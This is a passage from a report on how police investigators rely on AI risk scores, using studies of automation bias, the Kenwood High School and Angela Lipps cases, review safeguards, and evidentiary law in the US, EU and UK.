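The study closest to police work had similar results. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience to choose the crime hotspot to which police should send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, made an initial choice, saw the recommendation of a fictitious AI system and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they got no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one or both.

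The officers who got the combination trusted the system more, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But the officers overall chose correctly in only about four of eight rounds, and the other participants in about three. No format improved appropriate trust, which the researchers measured in four ways, including whether people followed correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones.

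The researchers decided in advance which choices were correct. The system was right in four rounds, so someone who copied its every recommendation would have done as well as the average officer. The notes were right in five rounds, so someone who always followed them would have done better.

However, the study's design made good decisions difficult. In five rounds only one of the two sources was right, and in three of those the researchers had rated both as equally trustworthy, which gave participants little basis for choosing. So the study doesn't rule out that explanations can help when there is something useful to explain.

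The result for the officers is especially uncertain. If the researchers divided them evenly, only three officers saw each format, and the paper reports their average trust without a significance test. In the much larger lay group, the format had no detectable effect on trust, although people considered the visual and combined explanations more useful than no explanation. Choosing a hotspot also differs from judging a picture or chat, because reviewers can open the picture or chat and check it, while nobody can establish for certain which hotspot was right.

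Still, the study is a good reason not to judge a display by how much officers like or trust it. Twelve of the lay participants said they simply followed the system when an explanation was hard to understand. A test of users' decisions could reveal this where a satisfaction survey might not. The test should also show the score at the same point as in practice, because whether officers see it before or after making a first judgement can affect how they use it.

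### What training should test

Training in this kind of reasoning works with both frequencies and probabilities, according to Fenwick and colleagues. American intelligence agencies must train their analysts in the ICD 203 standards every year, and a police unit could sensibly repeat its own training whenever it changes its software or the notice.

A test should include practice items with known outcomes, including harmless items with high scores and true cases with low scores. The unit can then compare each officer's decisions with those of someone who always followed the software. If the officer does no better, the human review adds little. The test should also include questions that check whether officers understand the notice.

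*The notice shows 32 in 100. You open 50 such pictures and find 20 true cases. Was the figure wrong?*

That isn't necessarily so. The expected number is about 16, but it would usually vary by chance between 10 and 22. The result is still worth reporting, so that the unit can add it to the next check.

*A neighbouring force, where 1 item in 100 is a true case, buys a tool that is 90% accurate for true cases and harmless items alike. How likely is a flagged item to be a true case?*

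Suppose a tool checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are true cases. It flags 90 of the true cases and 990 of the 9,900 harmless items. A flagged item therefore has about an 8% chance of being a true case, since 90 of the 1,080 flagged items are.

*The software gives a chat 32 in 100 and highlights "this is our secret". A colleague says that you now have two separate pieces of evidence against the sender. Is that right?*

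An investigator should not count a highlighted phrase as evidence in addition to the score, because if the highlight is accurate, the phrase has already raised the score. The score also applies to the chat and doesn't show who wrote it. The investigator should read the whole conversation and record what the messages show.

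## Over-reliance and selective reliance by investigators

An officer who passes that kind of test can still misuse the score in daily work. This can happen in three ways, and each shows up differently in a unit's records.

| Mistake | Invented example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong high score | An officer confirms a harmless medical picture with a score of 0.90 as abuse | A quick confirmation, no grounds beyond the score, and perhaps a later reversal |
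| Neglecting a true case with a low score | A grooming chat with a score of 0.04 stays unopened, or an officer closes it after a glance | Usually nothing, until a second report or a random sample brings the chat back |
| Accepting the score only when it fits a prior belief | An officer accepts a high score for a sender he already suspects and dismisses an equally high one for somebody else | Overrides that follow the officer's first impression, if anybody recorded it |

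The first two are forms of automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. The last is selective reliance, which is easy to mistake for healthy scepticism because the officer regularly disagrees with the software.

The easiest figure to extract from a log is the override rate, the share of items on which the officer's decision differs from the software's. A unit cannot interpret this rate without also knowing how often the software was wrong. In the invented unit, 475 of the 925 flags each month are wrong. An override rate of 5% would be far too low for these flags, because officers would override only 46 and accept at least 429 wrong ones. The same rate would be far too high for the 9,075 unflagged items, of which the software is wrong about roughly 50. If officers read all of those items and overrode 5%, or 454, at least 404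 of the overrides would be mistakes. Even if the override rate exactly matches the software's error rate, officers may be overriding the wrong items.

### Experiments with officers and civil servants

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock system that predicted escape routes. Officers read up to three reports, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each chose which of two locations to go to so they could close off the area. Interviews with other officers had shown which location fitted police experience. In the robbery it was the one near the highway, because such robbers nearly always escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either the location that fitted police experience or the other one, with or without a short explanation.

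The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice that matched it | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Trust was about 0.4 points higher for matching advice, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.003). Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice, but the 95% interval runs from 1% to 62%.

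Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they can therefore correct some faulty recommendations. Their data support a weaker conclusion. Officers' average trust in advice that contradicted their judgement was still above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers did not define either of the two locations officers chose between as correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether anybody corrected a mistake. They also left out of their analysis a group that had received no recommendation, which could have shown how often officers would have picked the recommended location anyway.

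Discounting advice that contradicts one's own view is not always a bias either. Suppose an officer has read a whole chat and thinks there is a 5% chance it is a true case. Software that used separate information then produces a finding with a likelihood ratio of 9. That raises the probability to 32%, so the officer is right to still think the chat is probably harmless.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for a less defensible kind of selectivity, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Their three experiments had between 605 and 1,345 participants each. In the first, people received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second, they also varied the teacher's ethnic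 background, and people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions, so the problem was not specific to algorithms.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it did not find the ethnic pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier participants were ordinary citizens, which could also explain the difference.

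Evidence of automation bias is much clearer in other fields. Selten and colleagues cite a 2017 review that documents it in aviation and health care, and a 2021 experiment in which explanations led people to follow incorrect recommendations.

A study of percentage scores in police work would help settle how far this applies to investigators. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists one such study, *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a master's project by Akue at Brunel University of London. Participants with law enforcement or intelligence experience read about an ambiguous counter-terrorism case. It has five possible warning signs, such as online searches and travel, each with context suggesting an innocent explanation. One group gets no AI input. The other four see a simulated risk score, with percentages for the model's accuracy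 and a suggested action. Participants then briefly explain their decision.

The listing describes the plan but gives no results. Akue wants at least 120 responses, or about 24 per group. With groups of that size, a difference must be about 35 percentage points (50% against 85%) for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Combining the four AI groups into pairs would lower the detectable difference to about 27 points, which is still large. Because the case has no right answer, the study can measure whether a score influences people but not whether it misleads them.

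### From escape routes to online content

Wrong high scores should be easier to catch in content work than in choosing between escape routes, because an officer can open a flagged picture but can't check which route is right. The teacher experiments are closer to reviewing a chat, since participants could compare a prediction with other evidence.

The Dutch officers each saw at most three recommendations, but a reviewer sees dozens of scores a week for years. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems, so the scepticism they measured could fade as officers get used to a tool that is usually right. They also point out that officers in the field often work in small teams and under pressure to decide quickly, conditions that a survey does not reproduce.

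The most common problem with low scores is that nobody opens the item, and none of these experiments covers it. Officers cannot judge a file they haven't seen, so the invented unit would still miss 50 true cases a month even if none of its officers were prone to automation bias.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Two recent American cases show how human checks can fail, although neither involved a content score. One started with a camera and the other with face recognition.

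On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, which searches school camera images for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a colleague from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen and three friends, handcuffed them and searched them.

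The check meant to catch false alarms had therefore worked, and somebody in the police department knew that this was a false alarm 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. But the original alert stayed available to everyone who had received it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received it, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message.

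The four students have since sued, and their account is harsher. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the lawsuit claims that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the complaint also claims the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that Omnilert's monitoring team had approved the image before sending it on. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, Omnilert's team, the principal, the school's police officer and the responding officers all had the image, and none of them stopped the response.

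The case suggests that a correct human decision is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who act. It is less clear evidence of automation bias, because it is unclear whether the principal deferred to the software or thought she saw a gun herself.

The alleged 90% would also have been a poor guide to the chance of a gun, unless alerts with that rating were far more reliable than the rest. The school system's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% required a call to police.

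### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman from Tennessee, on charges of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she had never been there. She spent more than five months in custody, and the charges were dismissed.

Fargo's police chief said his detectives misunderstood what the face-recognition software had compared (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run photos from suspects' fake IDs through their software, which led them to Lipps. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photos of the person at the bank. As the chief pointed out, the face on a fake ID need not belong to the person using it, so even a correct match would have linked Lipps only to the photo on the card.

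West Fargo had the same lead but decided it lacked the evidence to charge anybody over the incident in its own city. The chief said in KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* that other people came to Fargo's attention when it finally submitted its surveillance photos in March 2026.

Several people could have caught the mistake before the arrest. A detective compared the bank video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). But he did this after the match, and face-recognition software selects people because they resemble a photo. If one person in a million closely resembles a suspect, a search of 100 million faces can return about 100 lookalikes, and a detective would see a resemblance in every one. O'Neal's *Grandmother Held Without Bail After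 AI Software Error* recounts that a prosecutor then sought the warrant and a judge found probable cause. Lipps alleges that the file rested on the same match, in which case their review could add little. Bank records that placed her in Tennessee would have been an independent check, because they did not depend on her face.

Fargo denies that its detective relied on the match alone or presented it as a positive identification. But the city acknowledges in a court filing that its police had no formal written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in its use, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

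The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in which American police relied on face recognition. Such failures therefore recur, but the count can't be used to calculate an error rate because it omits searches that led to the right person or to nobody. Public cases are also nearly always about false alarms, because people who are wrongly arrested can sue, whereas a child whose case nobody opened may never learn that a report existed.

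### Judging the item before seeing the score

One remedy is to have officers record a judgement, such as "probably a true case", before the software shows its score. The unit can then check whether the score changed anyone's mind, which it couldn't work out later without that record. At 30 seconds per item, recording judgements for all 925 flagged items would take the invented unit less than eight hours a month.

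If the queue contains only flagged items, officers know what the software concluded, so their judgement is only partly independent. Mixing in some unflagged items, such as those from the monthly random sample, would help.

Recording a view may also make an officer more attached to it. That would be a real drawback if officers already trust advice mainly when it confirms what they think, as Selten and colleagues found. The hotspot experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues can't show whether choosing early helps or hurts, because every participant chose before seeing the recommendation. The main argument for this remedy is therefore what it lets a unit measure.

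### Written grounds

Officers can also be required to write down grounds that would justify the decision without the score. Such a rule would have exposed the gaps in evidence described in Lipps's complaint. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, the complaint states that no bank witness had identified her and that no transaction or record placed her in North Dakota.

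The complaint also states that West Fargo and the state of North Dakota already prohibited officers from relying exclusively on face-recognition results. Officers can formally comply with such a ban by taking any additional step, including looking at the suspect's photographs. A stricter rule would require evidence that the software did not use and that could have contradicted the match.

For a single picture there may be no such evidence, in which case the officer can describe what in the picture meets the legal definition, which at least requires looking at it. Reviewers with hundreds of items will tend to reuse stock phrases. A supervisor can test for this by giving a colleague the written grounds without the score or the decision. If the colleague can't tell what the officer decided, the grounds are not detailed enough.

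### A second reviewer

Suppose each reviewer in the invented unit wrongly confirms 20% of the 475 harmless flagged items, or 95 items. If two reviewers work independently and both have to confirm an item, only 4%, or 19 items, are wrongly confirmed. If the second reviewer sees the score and the first decision and simply agrees, the number stays at 95.

Requiring two reviewers to agree also loses more true cases. If each reviewer recognises 95% of the 450 flagged true cases, one reviewer alone misses about 23, but the agreement rule loses about 44. Sending disagreements to a third person would recover most of these extra cases.

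Reviewers are never fully independent, because they have similar training and the same pictures tend to fool them. The benefit will therefore be smaller than the multiplication suggests. A second review also exposes another person to abuse material, so it seems sensible to reserve it for items that may lead to an intrusive step.

The three officials in Baltimore County knew that the software had raised an alert and cancelled it anyway, so it is not always necessary to hide the software's output from reviewers for them to resist it. But their decision wasn't binding. Omnilert said afterwards that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In a content unit, this would mean that rejecting an item also withdraws or blocks every copy of the flag, including any that officers have forwarded.

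### Planted test items

The most direct way to measure reliance is to put test items like those used in training into the ordinary queue. The software errors among these items should be real, because invented errors may be too obvious.

Suppose two officers each judge 200 planted items, first without the score and then with it. The software is right on 140 of them. Without the score, each officer is right on 130 and disagrees with the software on 70. The software is right in 40 of those disagreements and the officer in the other 30.

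| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the software's answer when it was correct | 32 of 40 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Changed to the software's answer when it was incorrect | 3 of 30 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Still disagreed with the software at the end | 35 of 200 | 35 of 200 |
| Right at the end | 159 of 200 | 135 of 200 |

Both officers have an override rate of 17.5%, and both gave way to the software in half of their disagreements. But officer A mostly gave way when the software was right, while officer B's choices were no better than chance. Officer B ended up with fewer correct answers than the 140 the software got alone. On another 30 items, the officer and the software agreed from the start and were both wrong. Overrides can't reveal those mistakes, so a unit would find them only if it already knew the correct answers.

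The unit should count wrong high scores and wrong low scores separately, because an officer may question the high ones but accept the low ones. It can test for selective reliance with pairs of chats that differ only in a detail such as the sender's apparent ethnicity, much as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnicity. If officers accept the same high score for 60% of the chats in one version and 20% in the other, the difference can't come from the rest of the content.

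Small samples limit what such a test can establish about an individual. Officer A's three mistakes in 30 are consistent with a true error rate from 2% to 27%. The five officers in the invented unit open about 213 flagged items a week, or 43 each. Planting four items per officer per week would add 9% to the work, and at that rate each officer would take nearly a year to reach 200. Most units would have to pool results from several officers or set aside a day for testing, when officers would know they were being watched.

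Planted items have other drawbacks. Officers may recognise old files, and the unit has to make sure that a planted item never triggers a real warrant or report. Using real abuse images would expose staff to more of this material than their work requires.

Reviewing ordinary case records is cheaper than running these tests and complements them. Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), the policy the force adopted after the Lipps case, calls for a monthly review of each use of the technology, its documentation and the outcome of the case. A similar review of content scores would find cases where officers acted on a high score that was wrong, but it would miss true cases that nobody opened.

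### Time and workload limits

Rushed officers have less chance to look for contrary evidence, so a unit might limit how many items each officer reviews in a day. With a fixed number of officers, more items would then go unread. Suppose the officers have 100 hours a month in total. They can review 1,000 items at six minutes each, or 600 at ten minutes each. If the 400 items they drop have an average probability of 12%, they miss about 48 true cases. Slower review would have to prevent a lot of mistakes to justify missing those cases.

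The Kenwood case is mixed evidence. The officials who judged the alert correctly needed less than two minutes, while the principal acted more than ten minutes after they had finished. Seeing the cancellation on the same screen as the image would have helped her more than extra time. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false alarms a day. False alarms at that rate can also lead people to dismiss correct alerts.

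A limit on minutes may therefore be less useful than a short list of things an officer must open before deciding, such as the whole conversation and any earlier decision about the same item. The unit can drop the daily limit for reports of immediate danger and still require the list.

### Hiding the score after triage

Once the score has put an item in the queue, the officer often does not need to see it, because it was computed from the same picture the officer is viewing. Hiding the score removes the temptation to copy it, although the item's position in the queue still partly reveals it. The unit would have to store the score, because a prosecutor or a court may need it later.

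Whether hiding the score improves decisions depends on how officers use it. In the worked example, officer A would fall from 159 correct answers to 130 without the score, and officer B from 135 to 130. Even B, who can't tell good advice from bad, benefits slightly from the score, because when B and the software disagree, the software is right more often. If B had accepted 25 of the 30 incorrect answers instead of 15, B would have got five fewer answers right with the score than without it, so hiding it would have been better. A unit can't know whether hiding the score would help until it has measured reliance on correct and incorrect scores separately.

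A compromise is to reveal the score after the officer's first judgement, and only when the two disagree. In the example, each officer would then reassess 70 of the 200 items. However, officers would soon work out that no score means agreement, and might become more certain about the 30 items that both they and the software got wrong.

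## Using a score in warrants, case files and court

A score that officers never see can still matter legally, because without it, perhaps nobody would have opened the item. How much a score can contribute depends on what police want to do next. A lead is a reason to look further, and even a weak one can justify opening a report that police are already allowed to read. Grounds for an intrusive step, such as searching a home, are facts that a judge or a senior officer can assess beforehand. Proof of guilt has to cover every element of the offence, including who did it and what that person knew.

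In the invented unit, an unopened picture with a raw score of 0.90 had a 32% chance of being a true case. That score is a strong lead but doubtful grounds for searching a home. It has almost no value as proof, because by the time of a trial somebody has looked at the picture and can describe what it shows. Before any trial in England and Wales, prosecutors also have to decide whether to charge. For serious offences, a content score doesn't help with either part of the test that Taka and colleagues describe: the evidence must be admissible and reliable enough to make a conviction realistic, and a prosecution must be in the public interest.

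### Suspicion has no fixed percentage

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when none of them admitted owning it. The US Supreme Court upheld Pringle's arrest and wrote that probable cause, the American standard for an arrest or a search warrant, is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

The picture's 32% covers only whether the picture is illegal. In the cocaine case, the police had already found the drug and knew who was in the car, so someone who did the arithmetic anyway might give each man a one in three chance of being the owner. If there were a 50% chance that the account holder had knowingly kept the picture, given that it was illegal, the chance that he had committed an offence would be 16%, about half the figure for each man in the car.

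In English law, an arrest requires reasonable grounds to suspect. Lord Devlin described suspicion in a Privy Council appeal as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". The general power to search premises under a warrant requires reasonable grounds to believe, which is a more demanding standard. No statute sets a numerical probability for either standard.

Whether a picture met a fixed legal threshold would also depend on how the software's supplier groups the items. Suppose 40 of the unit's 300 reviewed pictures came from accounts that had sent the same picture to a doctor, and only one of the 40 was a true case. For a picture from such an account, both the 32% rate for all 300 pictures and the 2.5% rate for the 40 are correct. If the law set the threshold at 30%, police could meet it by using the rate for the larger group.

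### Can a group's frequency count against one person?

In *Putting Probability Back into Probable Cause* (2009), the American law professor Max Minzner argued that judges deciding on warrants should consider how often similar searches, or the same officer's earlier searches, had found what the officer expected. Officers already rely on frequencies when they write "in my experience", but nobody has counted them. On this view, a calibrated score is better than much of what judges accept now because its mistakes have been counted.

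The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to drug dogs in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). It held that a dog's satisfactory performance in training or certification can be enough reason to trust its alert, as long as the defendant has a chance to contest that evidence. But good results in training, like a supplier's claim of 90% accuracy, don't show how often an alert is right where true cases are rare. A judge therefore also needs to know how common true cases are where police use the tool.

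The standard objection is that a group's frequency isn't evidence about a particular member. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated it in 1977 with a rodeo that 1,000 people attend and 499 pay for. If the organisers sue a spectator picked at random, there is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, which ought to be enough in a civil case. Yet almost everybody thinks the spectator should win. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested in 2012 that this is because the evidence against him would be the same if he had paid.

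Unlike the rodeo figure, a score for a picture depends on the particular item. The software would probably have given the picture a lower score if it had shown a beach or a birthday cake. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a broader reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that all evidence rests on generalisations, including eyewitness evidence, which we trust because witnesses are often right.

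These replies work for judging the item but much less well for judging the account holder. A picture would get the same score whether the account holder took it, was sent it without asking or never opened it. Without further evidence, such as messages or a login, judging the account holder is therefore close to the rodeo problem.

In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) argues that AI must never create the justification for police actions. His examples come from the United States. Border Patrol software scans licence plate reader records and marks vehicles with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to stop. Immigration officers use Palantir's ELITE software, which gives a confidence score to the addresses of potential deportation targets. One officer testified that a raid had started with an ELITE lead, and that he did not know what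 evidence the system's recommendations were based on.

The most worrying example is Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app. According to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, immigration officials said that an officer may ignore a person's birth certificate if the app indicates that the person is an alien. The officer would then be following the app's estimate even though the birth certificate is stronger evidence.

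Laperruque's examples show why calibration isn't enough to support a warrant application, but he gives no error rates for ELITE or the driving software, so they don't show that a calibrated content score is useless as part of one. Even if ELITE's scores were perfectly calibrated, the officer could not have told a judge which facts pointed to that address. A score seems acceptable as one ground among several if the applicant can explain what it measures and how often it is wrong, and can add evidence about the person. Similarly, for later stages, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) would let AI inform a prosecutor or a judge, but would never let an algorithm alone determine charges, guilt or a sentence.

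### The chance of a flag and the chance of innocence

Suppose a prosecutor tells a court that the invented unit's software flags only 5% of harmless items, so a flagged item has a 95% chance of being illegal. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The 5% is the chance that a harmless item is flagged, but the court needs to know the chance that a flagged item is harmless. Of the 925 flagged items, 475 (51%) are harmless, so the chance that a flagged item is illegal is 49% rather than 95%.

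The defence can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the flag means nothing because the software flagged 475 harmless items that month. The flag raised the probability from 5% to 49%, which is far from proof but is a good reason to open the file.

English courts know this error from DNA cases. In *Doheny and Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal explained that if one person in a million has a given DNA profile, a matching suspect is one of perhaps 26 men in the United Kingdom who have it, and the other evidence has to show which of them left the stain. In a separate case that year, the same court strongly discouraged asking jurors to apply Bayes' theorem themselves. An expert explaining a flag in an English court would do better to give the counts, 450 true cases and 475 harmless items.

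The error can occur even when the quoted probability is tiny. In a hash-match case, a US appeals court cited an estimate that the chance of two files coincidentally sharing a hash value is less than one in nine quintillion. That estimate doesn't include the chance that an entry on the list is wrong or that the matching system has loose settings. Amazon retracted nearly all of its 2025 detections of supposedly known files, and a judge who had read only the quintillion figure would have had no reason to doubt any of them.

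### Counting one signal twice

Suppose the unit runs two tools on every item, and each tool flags 90% of true cases and 10% of harmless items. A flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 9. When both flag a picture, an officer multiplies the odds of 1 to 19 by 9 twice, gets odds of about 4.3 to 1, and writes in a warrant application that the picture is 81% likely to be illegal.

This is right only if the tools make their mistakes independently. If both react to the same feature, such as a large area of bare skin, they flag the same items and the probability stays at 32%.

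| Invented unit, 10,000 items | True cases flagged | Harmless items flagged | Chance that a flagged item is a true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Both tools, with independent errors | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| Both tools, with partly shared errors | 405 | 475 | 46% |
| Both tools, reacting to the same feature | 450 | 950 | 32% |

Most real tools will fall between the extremes, as in the third row, where the second tool also flags half of the harmless items the first flagged. The unit can measure this overlap on items it has already reviewed. Until then, it should treat the second flag as adding no evidence.

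The Supreme Court of California dealt with a version of this mistake in *People v. Collins* (1968). Witnesses to a robbery had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a black man with a beard and a moustache in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assigned a probability to each feature, multiplied them, and told the jury that there was one chance in 12 million that a random couple would match. The court overturned the conviction because nobody had produced evidence for the probabilities and the features were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches too.

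Repeated use of the same evidence may be harder to see in a police file. Suppose a platform's classifier flags a picture and the platform writes "apparent child sexual abuse" in its report. A force's software then rates the report as urgent and feeds that rating into a profile of the account holder. The investigator sees a flag, an urgent report and a high-risk profile, all based on one classifier's output for one picture.

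PROBabLE Futures, the research project behind the mapping by Taka and colleagues, has examined this kind of chain. Its researchers interviewed police officers, officials, lawyers, academics, oversight bodies and technology companies between May 2025 and January 2026. *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, including the risks that arise when AI outputs feed into further automated processes. The list of tools had meanwhile grown to 70, of which 27 were live, according to Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026).

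The concern, as Northumbria University summarises it, is that each stage may inherit errors from earlier ones and compound them. One common chain transcribes a recording and then translates the text. If the transcription gets a crucial sentence right 95% of the time, the translation 90% and a classifier 90%, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 77% of the time. The interviewers also found that the human review meant to catch such errors often exists in name only. The interviews show that people inside the system recognise the problem, but they can't establish how often a compounded error has harmed anyone.

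### Mock trials with AI evidence

Nobody yet knows how jurors would treat a content score. Mock trials could help, and Northumbria University's *Pathbreaking mock trials to test how AI evidence affects justice* (2026) announced a project covering courtrooms in Scotland, England and Wales. PROBabLE Futures lists the first of its two mock jury trials as held, but gives no verdict or findings.

During preparation, the project asked experts in policing, law, psychology, linguistics and the AI industry to look for weaknesses in the planned scenarios. PROBabLE Futures reports that the most frequent concern was that the weakness may lie in how people gathered the evidence, supervised the investigation and disclosed the material. The organisers had expected the hardest questions to be about the algorithms. A jury that spends its time on an unfamiliar tool may not notice that the investigation was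 thin. The arrest of Angela Lipps also involved human error, because detectives misunderstood which photographs the face-recognition software had compared.

The experts were more comfortable with transcription, which anyone can check against the recording, than with software that searches for an object using a witness's description. A score for a picture can be checked too, because a person can open the picture, but a score for how likely a user is to offend can't be checked this way. The experts' views come from a workshop, and jurors may react differently. According to Chen's *AI in COURT*, real judges in New Zealand are taking part in a comparable series that will test arguments about when AI-derived evidence is admissible.

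### European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI systems to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

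Software that scores only a picture appears to fall outside the ban because it doesn't predict what anyone will do. A tool that names likely future offenders from their contacts and opinions would be much closer to it. Fivecast's case study describes a search for "key instigators" that draws partly on associations. However, an EU police force could argue that specific threatening posts supplied the objective facts.

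Annex III of the Act lists the law-enforcement uses that count as high-risk. They include tools that assess the following:

- a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution
- a person's risk of offending or reoffending, where profiling isn't the only basis
- personality traits or past criminal behaviour

Lie detectors and similar tools are also on the list, as is the profiling of people while police detect, investigate or prosecute offences.

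A content score is hard to place on this list. Software that only sorts pictures for review may fall outside it, or may qualify for an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. Two police forces could therefore have different duties when using the same picture classifier, if only one uses its output to profile users.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU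 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The ban in Article 5 still applies.

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, the EU's data protection law for police, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise exceptions, but it must then provide safeguards that include at least a right to human intervention.

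Having an officer sign every decision may not take a force outside the rule on automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a loan. The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, so it doesn't directly bind courts that apply the police directive. But the two rules are worded similarly, and a force whose officers confirm nearly every flag would struggle to explain how its situation differs.

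### United Kingdom

In England and Wales, a defendant's main protection is the law on disclosure. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its case or assisting the defence. This duty continues throughout the proceedings. The Act's code of practice requires police to record and retain relevant material, and to pursue all reasonable lines of enquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect.

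The disclosure rules also cover scores that may weaken the case against a suspect. If the unit's software gave a chat a probability of 4% and an officer investigated the sender anyway, the low score may help the defence, even if the officer was right to ignore it. A test showing that the software often mistakes medical pictures for abuse may also help the defence. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training presentation on face recognition that told officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." An English officer who followed that advice would risk breaching the disclosure rules.

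Courts in England and Wales also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using figures from its faulty Horizon software. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on evidence generated by software. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) was one of the replies.

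The presumption fits probabilistic tools badly. The unit's software is working as its developer intended when it gives 0.90 to a group of pictures of which 32% are true cases, so evidence that the computer was working properly doesn't show that the score is accurate. In its response to a review of the criminal courts, PROBabLE Futures (2025) asked for urgent attention to reliability, validity, uncertainty and transparency before AI evidence becomes ubiquitous, and for lawmakers to consider new rules of evidence.

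Judges can already give opaque results little weight. In *Abbott v MOD*, a 2026 civil case, the High Court attached no weight to expert evidence that relied on an AI tool, because it was impossible to understand how the tool had reached its results or to examine its workings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) notes that the court didn't analyse the point in detail, so the decision is a weak precedent for criminal trials.

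The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British rule on automated decisions, so police can more easily make a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. They must offer safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, including data on ethnicity and health.

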